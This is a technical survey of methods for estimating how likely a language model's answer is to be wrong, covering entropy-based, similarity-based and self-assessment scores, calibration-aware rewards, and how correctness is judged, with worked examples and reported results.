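The exponential of the length-normalised negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the perplexity, and the exponential of its negative is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A ten-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has an NLL of 1.05, while a one-token answer with a probability of 0.5 has an NLL of 0.69, so the long answer looks less certain. Dividing by the number of tokens lowers the long answer's score to 0.11 and leaves the short answer's at 0.69, so the long answer then looks more certain.

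Normalising by length can also hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. In a ten-token sentence, nine routine tokens might each have a probability of 0.99 and the name of the city a probability of 0.3. The sentence's NLL is then 1.29, close to the 1.20 for the bare word "Sydney", but its NLL per token is only 0.13, a geometric mean probability of 0.88. The normalised score therefore suggests a fairly safe answer, although the city's probability is still 0.3. Normalising also breaks the link with exact-match loss, because the normalised score no longer ranks answers by p(y).

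### How G-NLL follows from zero-one loss

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, give a reason for scoring only the most likely string, y*. If the correct answer were drawn from the model's distribution, returning a string y would have an expected zero-one loss of 1 − p(y). This loss would be lowest for y*, at 1 − p(y*). Using −ln p(y*) as the score instead keeps the same ranking and is numerically more stable.

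Finding y* exactly would mean searching every possible string, so Aichberger and colleagues use greedy decoding instead. They call the resulting score G-NLL:

G-NLL = −Σ ln (largest token probability at step t)

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely string. In the Australian example, suppose that all the longer wordings, which have a combined probability of 0.5, begin with "The". Greedy decoding then starts with "The" and ends on a string with a probability of 0.1, which gives a score of 2.30 instead of 1.20. Such misses seem to matter little in practice. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, Aichberger and colleagues also tried beam search, which extends several partial answers at once. It improved the score only slightly, whereas scoring one randomly sampled answer did clearly worse than greedy decoding.

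The derivation in their paper contains a small error. The zero-one score as they write it has an expected value of p(y*) × (1 − p(y*)), which is 0.09 whether the string's probability is 0.1 or 0.9. The ordinary zero-one loss used above gives the result they state.

These scores also leave out part of the risk. The full formula compares the model with every other plausible setting of its parameters, as an ensemble does for classifiers. This comparison is very hard to estimate for a model with billions of parameters, so the scores measure only the risk that would remain if the model's probabilities were correct.

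### Entropy over strings

Replacing zero-one loss with log loss, one of the proper scoring rules, gives predictive entropy, the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers:

PE = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

The sum runs over every possible string, so nobody can compute it directly for a real model. But it is also the average NLL of the model's answers, so averaging the NLLs of M sampled answers gives an estimate.

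For the seven strings in the Australian example, the entropy is 1.83 nats, and ten samples would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.15. Real models have far more possible strings, with a much wider range of probabilities, which makes the estimate less stable. Aichberger and colleagues derive how many samples are enough for a given accuracy. By their bound, about 740 samples are enough to get within 0.5 nats of the entropy with 95% probability when log-probabilities span 10 nats. About ten are enough to get equally close to the NLL of the most likely string, provided that strings within 0.5 nats of it hold 30% of the probability. Fewer samples may do in both cases. In their experiments, they used ten samples for the entropy scores and a single greedily decoded answer for the NLL of the most likely string.

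### Semantic entropy

Much of the 1.83 nats comes from different ways of saying "Sydney". Semantic entropy, the score of Kuhn and colleagues, removes this part by working with meanings:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) adds up the probabilities of all answers with meaning c

The calculation has four steps.

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Compare them in pairs with a natural language inference model, a smaller model that judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Two answers share a meaning if each implies the other.
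3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

If two groups of answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, semantic entropy is 0.61 nats. A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, ignores the model's probabilities and uses the share of samples in each group, so it works when a company provides only the text of a model's answers. Farquhar and colleagues used this version in a 2024 *Nature* article.

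Counting samples makes the score coarse. If a model gives one meaning a probability of 0.9, ten samples will all have that meaning about 35% of the time. The discrete score is then zero, the same as if that meaning had a probability of 1.

The grouping step also treats answers as either the same or different in meaning, even when their meanings only partly overlap. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model is asked which city Zeus was the patron god of, and the answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor completely different. The inference model may also match A with B and B with C but not A with C, in which case the groups depend on the order of comparison.

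Semantic entropy is based on log loss, so it differs from the meaning-match risk in the table above and can rank questions differently. For example, the model might answer another question with a probability of 0.75 on one meaning and 0.05 on each of five others. The estimated risk of error would be 0.25, lower than the 0.30 for the Australian question, but semantic entropy would be 0.96 instead of 0.61, because it also increases when the remaining probability is split among more meanings. That split is not useful for estimating the risk that the leading answer is wrong. Aichberger and colleagues mention a direct measure of this risk, one minus the probability of the most likely meaning, but leave it for future work. It also needs repeated sampling.

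Every sampled score also depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Herbold and Lemmerich point out that changing it amounts to using a different language model. If the choice between the two cities came down to one token with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 would square these and rescale them to 0.84 and 0.16. The lower temperature would cut the estimated risk of "Sydney" nearly in half without adding any information about Australia to the model.

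Aichberger and colleagues compared the scores on trivia, questions typed into Google, and elementary arithmetic problems, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They chose the sampling temperature separately for each dataset. The AUROCs below are averages over 18 combinations of model, answer length and method of judging correctness.

| Score | Answers generated | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
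| Predictive entropy | 10 | 0.677 |
| Predictive entropy, length-normalised | 10 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.690 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 10 | 0.703 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | 0.707 |
| G-NLL | 1 | 0.721 |

G-NLL was best in 13 of the 18 combinations and took about a tenth of the computation. Three of the five combinations where it was not best involved answers in full sentences, where wording has more effect on a string's probability. G-NLL's lead may be partly due to the test, because Aichberger and colleagues judged the correctness of the greedily decoded answer, which is the answer G-NLL scores, whereas the entropies describe the question as a whole. The differences between the six scores are also small compared with how far all of them fall short of a perfect 1.

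### Scores from graded similarity

Lin and colleagues sample m answers, measure how similar each pair is, and compute a score from the table of similarities, without sorting the answers into groups. Their simplest measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words that two answers share by the number of distinct words in both. It takes little compute, but it gives "Sydney is the capital" and "Sydney is not the capital" a similarity of 0.8. Their other measures use a natural language inference model's probability that one answer implies the other, or one minus its probability that the first contradicts the second.

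The degree score is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of samples:

U_Deg = 1 − (1/m²) Σ s(y_i, y_j)

Averaging over only the pairs that include a given answer gives a score for that answer, the graded-similarity risk from the first table. In their own tests, Vashurin and colleagues found that this score reliably performed better than scores that pool all the pairs.

A further score, EigV, gives a continuous count of the meanings among the samples. It treats the answers as points in a network, with the similarities as the strengths of the links. From the network Lin and colleagues compute a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian, whose eigenvalues λ show how the points cluster:

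U_EigV = Σ max(0, 1 − λ_k)

If every similarity is either 0 or 1 and the answers fall into clean groups, this score equals the number of groups. It is 2 for the answers "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth". Partial similarities give values in between. The score is a useful measure of spread, but it can't be a probability of error because it counts meanings.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia, school mathematics and programming tasks. The degree and EigV scores did best overall, although the results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Aichberger and colleagues left similarity-based scores like these out of their comparison, so this result is consistent with the success of G-NLL there. Ou and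 colleagues also found that larger models have lower uncertainty scores, which is desirable only if their error rates are correspondingly lower.

### Combining probability and similarity in CoCoA

Similarity scores discard the model's probabilities, and string probabilities ignore meaning. CoCoA, the method of Vashurin and colleagues, multiplies the two kinds of score:

U_CoCoA(y) = u(y) × average dissimilarity between y and the samples

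Here u(y) can be 1 − p(y), the NLL or another score based on token probabilities. In the Australian example, with yes-or-no similarity, using 1 − p(y) gives "Sydney" a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and using the NLL gives 1.20 × 0.3 = 0.36. The score is high only if the string is improbable and the alternatives are also dissimilar to it.

Vashurin and colleagues fit this into the minimum-Bayes-risk account by defining the loss as r(y, y′) = u(y) × (1 − s(y, y′)). The factor u(y) doesn't depend on y′, so it can correctly be taken out of the average. But it makes the loss depend on the probability the model gave its answer, and the harm done by telling someone that Sydney is the capital doesn't depend on that. With exact match or meaning match, the expected loss is the probability of error under the model's own distribution, which is 0.3 here. CoCoA's score of 0.21 is lower and isn't a probability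 of anything. CoCoA is better regarded as a way of ranking answers, and its justification has to come from tests.

To avoid the extra computation of sampling, Vashurin and colleagues also train a small model that takes the language model's internal representation of its answer and predicts the average dissimilarity. They report almost no loss of performance. The training needs no correct answers because the small model learns to predict the language model's inconsistency rather than its errors.

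### When many answers are right

Many of these scores are based on the assumption that agreement among a model's answers can stand in for confidence. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) name this assumption in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. It can fail, for example, when a question has several right answers.

Suppose a model knows 20 desert animals and, when asked to name one, gives each a probability of 0.05. Every answer is right, so the risk of error is zero. But the entropy over meanings is ln 20, or 3.00 nats, and the estimated risk of any particular answer is 0.95. This overestimate comes from the loss, which counts "camel" as a mistake when it is compared with "scorpion", and not from the model's distribution.

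*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures how much this matters, using 539 sets of three related questions built from an existing collection of questions with several answers. One question in each set has a single correct answer. Another accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third is ambiguous because it lacks a detail needed to answer it, such as the year or the tournaments it refers to. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and human annotators accepted, edited or rejected each one. They edited 218 of the 592 drafts of ambiguous questions.

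The study tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. GPT-5 judged the answers, and agreed with a human annotator on at least 98% of a sample of each type. The main measure was the prediction rejection ratio. It discards answers from the highest score downwards and tracks the accuracy of those that remain, so that random discarding scores 0 and a perfect ordering scores 1. These are the averages over the five models for some of the scores described above:

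| Score | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer and ambiguous | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| NLL, length-normalised | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.372 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Degree | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
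| CoCoA with NLL | 0.596 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.410 |

All 16 scores did worse on average on questions with several valid answers than on questions with one. Three of the five models were more accurate on the multiple-answer questions and the other two were only slightly less accurate, so these questions were not much harder. Gemma's accuracy rose from 69.0% to 76.6%, while the rejection ratio of its semantic entropy fell from 0.605 to 0.484. Its correct answers had higher entropy scores, which overlapped more with the scores of its wrong answers.

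The results differ widely between models. For semantic entropy, nearly nine-tenths of the average drop comes from the two most accurate models, Llama 3.3 70B, whose ratio fell from 0.743 to 0.237, and GPT-4.1, whose ratio fell from 0.454 to 0.252. The ratio barely changed for Qwen and rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that a small model may know only one valid answer and repeat it, while a larger one spreads its probability over several. If so, this failure could get worse as models learn more.

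### When the question is ambiguous

In *Why Don't You Know?*, models given ambiguous questions mostly settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, although ambiguity might be expected to produce a wide spread of answers. Their uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on ordinary wrong answers, so a system that relied on the scores would fail to flag many of these answers. The models asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of cases, and three of the five never did.

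Two features of the design make this result harder to interpret. The prompt told the models to give only the answer, in one sentence, which discourages them from asking for clarification. The study also counted every definite answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, even if it matched the intended one. Adding these questions therefore raised GPT-4.1's error count from 28 on the 539 single-answer questions to 567 on the combined set of 1,078. The rejection ratios for the two sets come from quite different tasks, and the one based on 28 errors is imprecise. The low scores on ambiguous questions are better evidence of the problem than the size of the drop.

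Two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, show a similar pattern. Both reason before answering and don't reveal their token probabilities, so the study could only test scores based on the text of their answers. For GPT-5.4, EigV fell from 0.729 on single-answer questions to 0.405 with several valid answers and to 0.445 with ambiguous questions added. For GPT-5.6, it fell from 0.506 to 0.314 and 0.304. Counting the distinct meanings among GPT-5.6's answers gave −0.029 when several answers were valid, no better than discarding answers at random.

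### When the model repeats a mistake

The opposite failure is a narrow spread around a wrong answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Sydney", in all its wordings, a total probability of 0.98. The semantic entropy is 0.10 and the estimated risk is 0.02, but the answer is wrong. The loss is appropriate here, since Sydney and Canberra can't both be the capital. The estimate fails because it uses the model's answers as a stand-in for the truth. Aichberger and colleagues name consistently inaccurate training data as one cause. Sampling more answers won't help, because the extra samples come from the same distribution.

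Mistakes of this kind are common enough to affect every score. G-NLL has an average AUROC of 0.721, which means that if one wrong answer and one right answer are picked at random, the wrong one has the lower uncertainty score about 28% of the time.

The original example shows why no formula of this type can solve the problem. If the two cities were swapped, so that the five wordings with a total probability of 0.7 meant "Canberra" and the other two meant "Sydney", string entropy would still be 1.83, semantic entropy 0.61 and the estimated risk of the leading answer 0.3, but that answer would now be right. The figure of 0.3 could still be accurate as an average, if about 30% of the answers to which a model gives a probability of 0.7 are wrong. Testing this requires checking answers against the truth. The spread of answers does not contain the information needed to distinguish the two versions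 of the example.

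## Scores from models trained or asked to predict their own errors

If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.98 as the capital of Australia, nearly every sample will repeat the mistake, so comparing samples can't reveal it. Other methods estimate the probability of error directly, either by asking the model about its own answer or by learning from examples with known answers, as DEUP does for image classifiers.

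| Method | Input | Labels needed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | The question and the model's answer | None | The probability of "True" as the next token |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | A right-or-wrong verdict for each training example | An estimated probability of being right |
| Stated confidence | The question and a request for a percentage | None, unless the developer trains the model for this | A percentage written as text |

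Each output is a confidence, so one minus the output is an estimate of the risk of error.

### Asking whether an answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, computed P(True) for Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters.

1. The model answers a question.
2. A second prompt repeats the question, shows the proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False.
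3. The probability that the model gives to option (A) as its next token is the score.

The model usually gives some probability to tokens other than "True" and "False". One variant of the P(True) baseline in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) therefore divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" has 0.20, the score is 0.75 and the estimated risk of error is 0.25.

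P(True) doesn't count alternative answers as evidence of error. A model that knows 20 desert animals can give "camel" a P(True) near 1, even if it would name a camel only once in 20 tries. This matters for programming problems, where Kadavath and colleagues found that entropy became worse at predicting success as their models grew, because the larger models solved harder problems but also wrote more varied correct programs.

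"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being true. The scores separated right from wrong answers, but without solved examples in the prompt, most were close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 solved examples from the same task made them reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, more so for short answers than for programs and written-out mathematics. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones.

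Self-evaluation can fail badly. In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39% of a set of Indian riddles, then judged whether each of its answers was right. It said "yes" to all of its right answers and more than 95% of its wrong ones, so a "yes" raised the chance that an answer was right from 39% to only about 40%. Using a probability instead of a yes or no keeps more information, but the probability may still not be useful. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.36 and 0.37 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judging its answers to school science questions. Lower scores are better, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

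### Fitting a probe to the model's activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input.

1. The model answers many questions with known answers, and a correctness function marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The developer records the activations h from one layer, usually at the last token of the question or answer.
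3. A training program finds weights w and a constant b that make the formula below fit the verdicts.
4. For a new question, the same formula gives the confidence.

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Probe training usually minimises log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, so a probe with enough data and the capacity to represent the right pattern will output the frequency of correct answers among similar activations. Once trained, the probe takes almost no extra computation to run.

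Activations recorded before the model answers can only predict how well it will do on the question. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe trained on such activations predicted whether a program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881. A probe given only the prompt's length reached 0.657, so part of the result could be due to longer prompts describing harder problems.

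Kadavath and colleagues trained a similar predictor, called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added an output for the prediction and trained it together with the whole model. P(IK) thus estimates how often the model's sampled answers to a question are right, not whether a particular answer is right.

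These are its AUROCs for separating questions that the largest model usually answered correctly from the rest:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia alone gave scores better than chance on every task, but most gaps between the columns are large. The scores' calibration transferred worse than their ordering. On the missing-word task, the predictor trained on trivia gave low confidence to nearly everything.

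A predictor like this could be learning only which questions are hard for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size with different training data. On trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly, each model's average P(IK) was higher for the questions it got right (0.463 versus 0.408 for the first model, and 0.477 versus 0.409 for the second). The predictors had therefore learned something about their own models, but the differences are only six or seven percentage points. P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. For one question about a rodeo hall of fame, adding a relevant Wikipedia article raised it from 18% to 78%.

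### Asking for a percentage

A user can also ask the model to state the probability that its answer is right. This requires neither labels nor access to activations or token probabilities, so it works with models that output only text.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested several ways of asking a model for its confidence. Some prompts requested one guess with a probability. Others requested several guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the guess with the highest probability. The numbers below are calibration errors for GPT-3.5, which measure the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

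| Source of confidence | Trivia | Science exams | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated, with one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated, with four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated on all three sets. Asking for four guesses improved calibration further, but reasoning step by step before answering did not. The ordering of answers by confidence improved much less than calibration did. On trivia questions, the stated probability for a single guess scored 0.879, compared with 0.869 for agreement between samples, on a measure of how accurate the remaining answers are as the least confident ones are dropped. All the methods did poorly on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

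The reliability of stated confidence still varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores (lower is better) from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was underconfident on every type of question, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two models did better than the human tester, but newer models were not always better than older ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time, while the confidence stated by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was closer to its actual accuracy. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's percentages were between 90 and 100, so they can do little to separate doubtful answers from safe ones.

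The evidence conflicts on how well stated confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the stated confidence of two models on trivia, well above the 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. These figures rest on only nine errors by one model and eight by the other. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found the reverse pattern in four families of open models, which stated moderate confidence in correct answers and high confidence in invented facts, giving AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36, worse than chance. Good results for one model and one kind of question are therefore weak evidence about another.

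Confidence scores also depend on how the request is worded. In the trivia study, asking again about the same answers with equivalent prompts shifted the scores by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. With a cut-off of 0.8, this changed between 4% and 9% of the decisions to accept an answer.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model tries many solutions, and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and stating 100% confidence every time doesn't reduce the reward.

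Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

Suppose the answer is right with probability p. The average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Subtracting this from p, the average value of c, gives:

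average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so a model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the model earns an average of 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.45 for stating 50%, and 0.40 for stating 100%.

The p² term means the model earns more for answers that are more likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would not do this, because a model could avoid it entirely by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of zero. Log loss has the same problem even when combined with the reward for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero earned by an absurd answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for bounded proper scoring rules with a suitable weight, but log loss is unbounded.

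*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula another way, by averaging a reward over users with different tolerances for error.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that many questions lacked the evidence for an answer. The table compares their reward with the ordinary reward on new questions of the same kind and on six other collections.

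| Training and source of confidence | AUROC, same kind | Calibration error, same kind | AUROC, other | Calibration error, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, answer's token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary reward, second language model as classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
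| Reward with Brier penalty, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With the penalty, accuracy was slightly lower on the kind of question used in training (62.1% versus 63.0% without it) and higher on other kinds (56.2% versus 53.9%). The new reward also transferred best, but its calibration error of 0.21 was still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, a second language model ranked new mathematics answers better than the stated confidence did (AUROC 0.78 versus 0.67).

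Later work has changed both the reward and the output. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues against having the model write its confidence as text, because in practice the model uses only a handful of values, and because a reward guides training less precisely than a direct measure of how each weight affects the confidence. It instead proposes a numerical output that training can adjust directly.

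### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

A good score after training doesn't reveal what the model learned to detect. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated this with ten open-weight models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions because the model's probability for every option can be read exactly, without sampling. Two quantities describe its behaviour on each question:

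accuracy = probability of the correct option

consistency = 1 − (entropy over the options / ln M), where M is the number of options

Consistency is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when all the options are equally likely. It doesn't depend on which option is correct.

Yax and colleagues trained each model, together with a linear probe on its final activations, to predict its accuracy on a question before answering. The training questions came from MMLU-Pro (general science and humanities), MedMCQA (medicine) and generated arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each had four-option and ten-option versions, making five datasets in all. They held out whole topics for testing, including philosophy, ophthalmology and easy multiplication. They trained each model five times on each dataset.

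Before training, the percentages the models stated had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, though part of this change could come from the switch from a written percentage to a probe.

The 0.73 covers two different patterns. On the medical test topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predicted accuracy correlated at 0.81 with its actual accuracy but at 0.94 with its consistency. The model predicted high accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was often lower. On arithmetic questions with four options, its predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

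Subtracting the predictions' correlation with consistency from their correlation with accuracy shows how general this is. A negative difference means the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

| Training questions | Test questions | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | New topics from the same collection | −0.12 |
| Arithmetic | New category of arithmetic | +0.27 |
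| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five test sets | −0.13 |

Easy multiplication is much closer to the other arithmetic problems than philosophy is to physics or law, so Yax and colleagues measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to its nearest training questions. The further a question was from them, the more closely the prediction matched consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49).

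The order of learning fits this explanation. Early in training, predictions followed consistency. Later they matched accuracy almost perfectly on the MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA training questions, but not on the new topics. A probe tested on questions that closely resemble its training questions can therefore look much better than it will be on a new subject.

The probe might have been picking up consistency from the final activations, which directly determine the option probabilities. Moving it to the middle of the network lowered the overall correlation with accuracy from 0.73 to 0.55. The gap in favor of consistency on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA stayed almost the same, at −0.13, while the gap in favor of accuracy on arithmetic nearly disappeared. The models evidently used a signal from well before the output.

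These results are discouraging for detecting confident errors. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is 0.88 whether its top option is right or wrong, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A prediction based only on consistency would be the same in both cases, just as semantic entropy stayed the same when "Sydney" and "Canberra" changed places. On an unfamiliar subject, the trained predictor therefore does little more than quickly estimate how much the model's answers vary.

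The experiments covered only fairly small models answering questions without written reasoning. Larger models that reason before answering may have better signals of error.

### When direct methods catch confident errors

Direct methods catch some mistakes that agreement between samples misses. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes with semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, the collection of common misconceptions that Tian and colleagues also used. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, while the probes scored 0.77 to 0.92. In the trivia study, all the samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, yet stated confidence ranked the answers well.

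A probe has access to more information than a comparison of answers does. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a mathematics question where a small model's samples agree on a wrong answer, but its activations resemble those for uncertain answers. Whether a probe learns to use that information depends on its training examples. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference in activations between right and wrong answers over 50 questions. The pattern from school science questions also worked on related subjects, but not on TruthfulQA, which needed its own labelled examples. *No Answer Needed* (2025) is more encouraging, since a probe trained on trivia transferred better than the alternatives to every other collection except school mathematics. A developer who expects a particular kind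 of misconception can collect examples and train a probe to detect it, but this isn't possible for misconceptions that nobody has noticed.

A model trained to predict its own errors also learns the definition of an error used in its labels. Kadavath and colleagues marked trivia answers by comparing strings, Damani and colleagues required an exact match on their multi-paragraph questions, and the code study used unit tests. Liang and colleagues observe that studies often compare their results despite judging correctness differently. Suppose 80% of a model's answers to one kind of question are right, but the marking program rejects one right answer in ten because of its wording. A probe trained on these labels will learn a confidence of 0.72 instead of 0.80, and more examples marked by the same program will only bring it closer to 0.72.

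## Deciding what counts as an error in generated text

Evaluators need a correctness function to decide whether a generated answer is wrong, which they don't need for a classifier's label. The function typically takes the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and returns "right" or "wrong". A model's risk of error on a question can therefore depend on which function the evaluator picks.

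### Comparing an answer with a reference

Suppose the question is "When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon?" and the reference answer is "20 July 1969". One model gives a long, correct answer: "The lunar module landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, and Neil Armstrong stepped onto the surface several hours later." Another gives a short, wrong one: "20 July 1968".

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is the same string as the reference. It works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, but it rejects a correct answer if the model adds even one word.

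Word-overlap measures are more lenient. ROUGE, which began as a way to assess summaries, counts what the answer and the reference have in common. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Precision divides the overlap by the length of the answer, and recall divides it by the length of the reference. The usual score, F1, combines the two:

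F1 = 2 × overlap / (length of answer + length of reference)

The long answer has 21 words and contains all three words of the reference, so its F1 is 6/24, or 0.25. The short answer shares two of its three words with the reference, so its F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, combines precision scores for word sequences of several lengths and penalises answers shorter than the reference.

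| Measure | Long, correct answer | Short, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-2, F1 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| BLEU, sequences of one and two words | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L, recall only | 1.00 | 0.67 |

An evaluator needs a threshold to decide from these scores whether an answer is correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists published evaluations that set it at 0.3 or 0.5 for F1 scores, or tried several values between 0.1 and 1. At either 0.3 or 0.5, ROUGE-L F1 misclassifies both of these answers. No threshold would classify both correctly, because the wrong answer has the higher score.

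Recall does separate the two answers, since extra words don't lower it. But the wrong answer "It landed on 20 July 1968, not 20 July 1969" also has a recall of 1. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could score well on recall by listing several wrong answers alongside the right one.

Embedding similarity compares meanings instead of words. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and the score measures how close two lists are. A paraphrase can therefore score highly even if it shares no words with the reference. However, two texts can be close in meaning and still give different answers, such as two dates a year apart. The method also needs a threshold for counting an answer as correct, and Santilli and colleagues found that the best threshold varied between tasks and depended heavily on how wordy the answers were.

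One study compared seven correctness functions with human verdicts on 450 answers, each rated by four people. LLM judges and AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency, agreed best with the raters, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. Most of the other word-overlap and embedding measures agreed poorly, and a few did no better than chance at commonly used thresholds. ROUGE-L F1 was biased towards short answers, and such a bias can also distort comparisons between uncertainty scores that depend on length.

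### Judges, human raters and tests

An LLM judge reads the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer is right. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the judge was GPT-4o mini, which labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. The study checked the judge and ROUGE-L, with a threshold of 0.3, against the consensus of three human annotators on 200 answers. Both methods caught about 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong. But the annotators agreed with 74% of the judge's rejections, compared with 40% of ROUGE-L's. The study deliberately sampled many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so neither of these last two percentages would hold for an ordinary set of questions.

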